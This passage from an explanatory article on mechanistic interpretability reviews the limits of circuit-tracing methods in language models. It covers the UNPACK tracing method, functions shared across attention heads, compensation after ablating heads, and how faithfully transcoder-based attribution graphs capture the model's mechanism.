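Even so, UNPACK found the known connections for indirect object identification in the smallest GPT-2 model. Chen and colleagues started from each mover head and ranked the earlier heads that contributed to its queries. An inhibition head appeared in every case, with a median rank of 1. Previous-token heads were among the contributors to the induction heads' keys in 98% of cases, with a median rank of 3. But these rankings considered only the type of composition where earlier research had found the connection, and researchers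 studying an unknown circuit wouldn't know which type to examine.

Following all three types also matters. When UNPACK followed only keys, with otherwise identical settings, the share of prompts in which the correct name scored highest fell from 97% to 21%.

Tracing attention head by head is misleading if the model spreads one function over several heads. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues tested this by learning features that an attention layer moves between positions. One version allowed several heads to move a feature together, and another limited each feature to a single head. The single-head version usually needed two to four times as many active features for the same accuracy, and its features were harder to interpret. In a related test, learning features from two layers together took about half as many active features as learning them from each layer separately.

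Jermyn and colleagues present these results as preliminary. The results suggest that heads share functions, but they don't identify a particular function that researchers would miss by examining heads one at a time. In May 2026, Luger and colleagues still knew of no confirmed example in a real language model.

### Compensation after an intervention

Removing one head may change little because another takes over, as with the tokens in the three-token OR. Kamath and colleagues saw signs of this with the "Aunt Sally" prompt. To stop the model from repeating "Sally", they had to change the keys of roughly 3–10% of all heads. When they froze the attention of the other heads, fewer than half as many changes were enough.

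*Causal Head Gating* (Nam, 2025) reports that language models contain several small sets of heads, each sufficient for the same task, and that a head's role depends on which other heads are active. A circuit that can perform a task alone may therefore not be the only one the model uses. Methods such as UNPACK and ACC++ trace an ordinary run, so they don't trigger compensation by other components, but they can't be used to predict what the model would do if a traced component were missing.

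### How much of the behaviour do the graphs cover?

Attribution graphs also depend on how well the transcoder imitates the model. Ameisen and colleagues tested their largest transcoder for the 18-layer model on prompts where the model was right but less than 80% confident. When they replaced the MLPs with the transcoder, the most likely next token stayed the same in only 50% of cases.

The error terms make the output exact for a particular prompt, but a trace can't continue past them because they have no inputs. In one representative graph, about 61% of the total influence on the output started at the input tokens rather than at error terms. With separate transcoders for each layer, the figure was 37%. Kamath and colleagues showed that heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku attend to an option in a multiple-choice question because of a feature for correct answers, but error terms stopped them from finding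 out how the model recognises the correct option.

A graph can reproduce the model's output exactly without reflecting its real mechanism. To test whether the graph reflects that mechanism, Ameisen and colleagues suppressed individual features in the original model and measured the effect on later features. The effects had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence in the graph. When they made the same change in the original model and in the version behind the graph, the results were fairly similar one layer later (cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew considerably over further layers.

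The transcoder can also hide steps. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph built with a separate transcoder for each layer contained a chain of seven features for Copenhagen. A cross-layer transcoder merged them into features in the first layer, which makes the graph easier to read, but the graph may differ from how the model works.

In 2025, the same research team used attribution graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku and gained satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts it tried. Those graphs did not explain attention scores. Kamath and colleagues later explained some cases that the earlier graphs could not, but they studied selected examples and did not measure how much the overall share improved.
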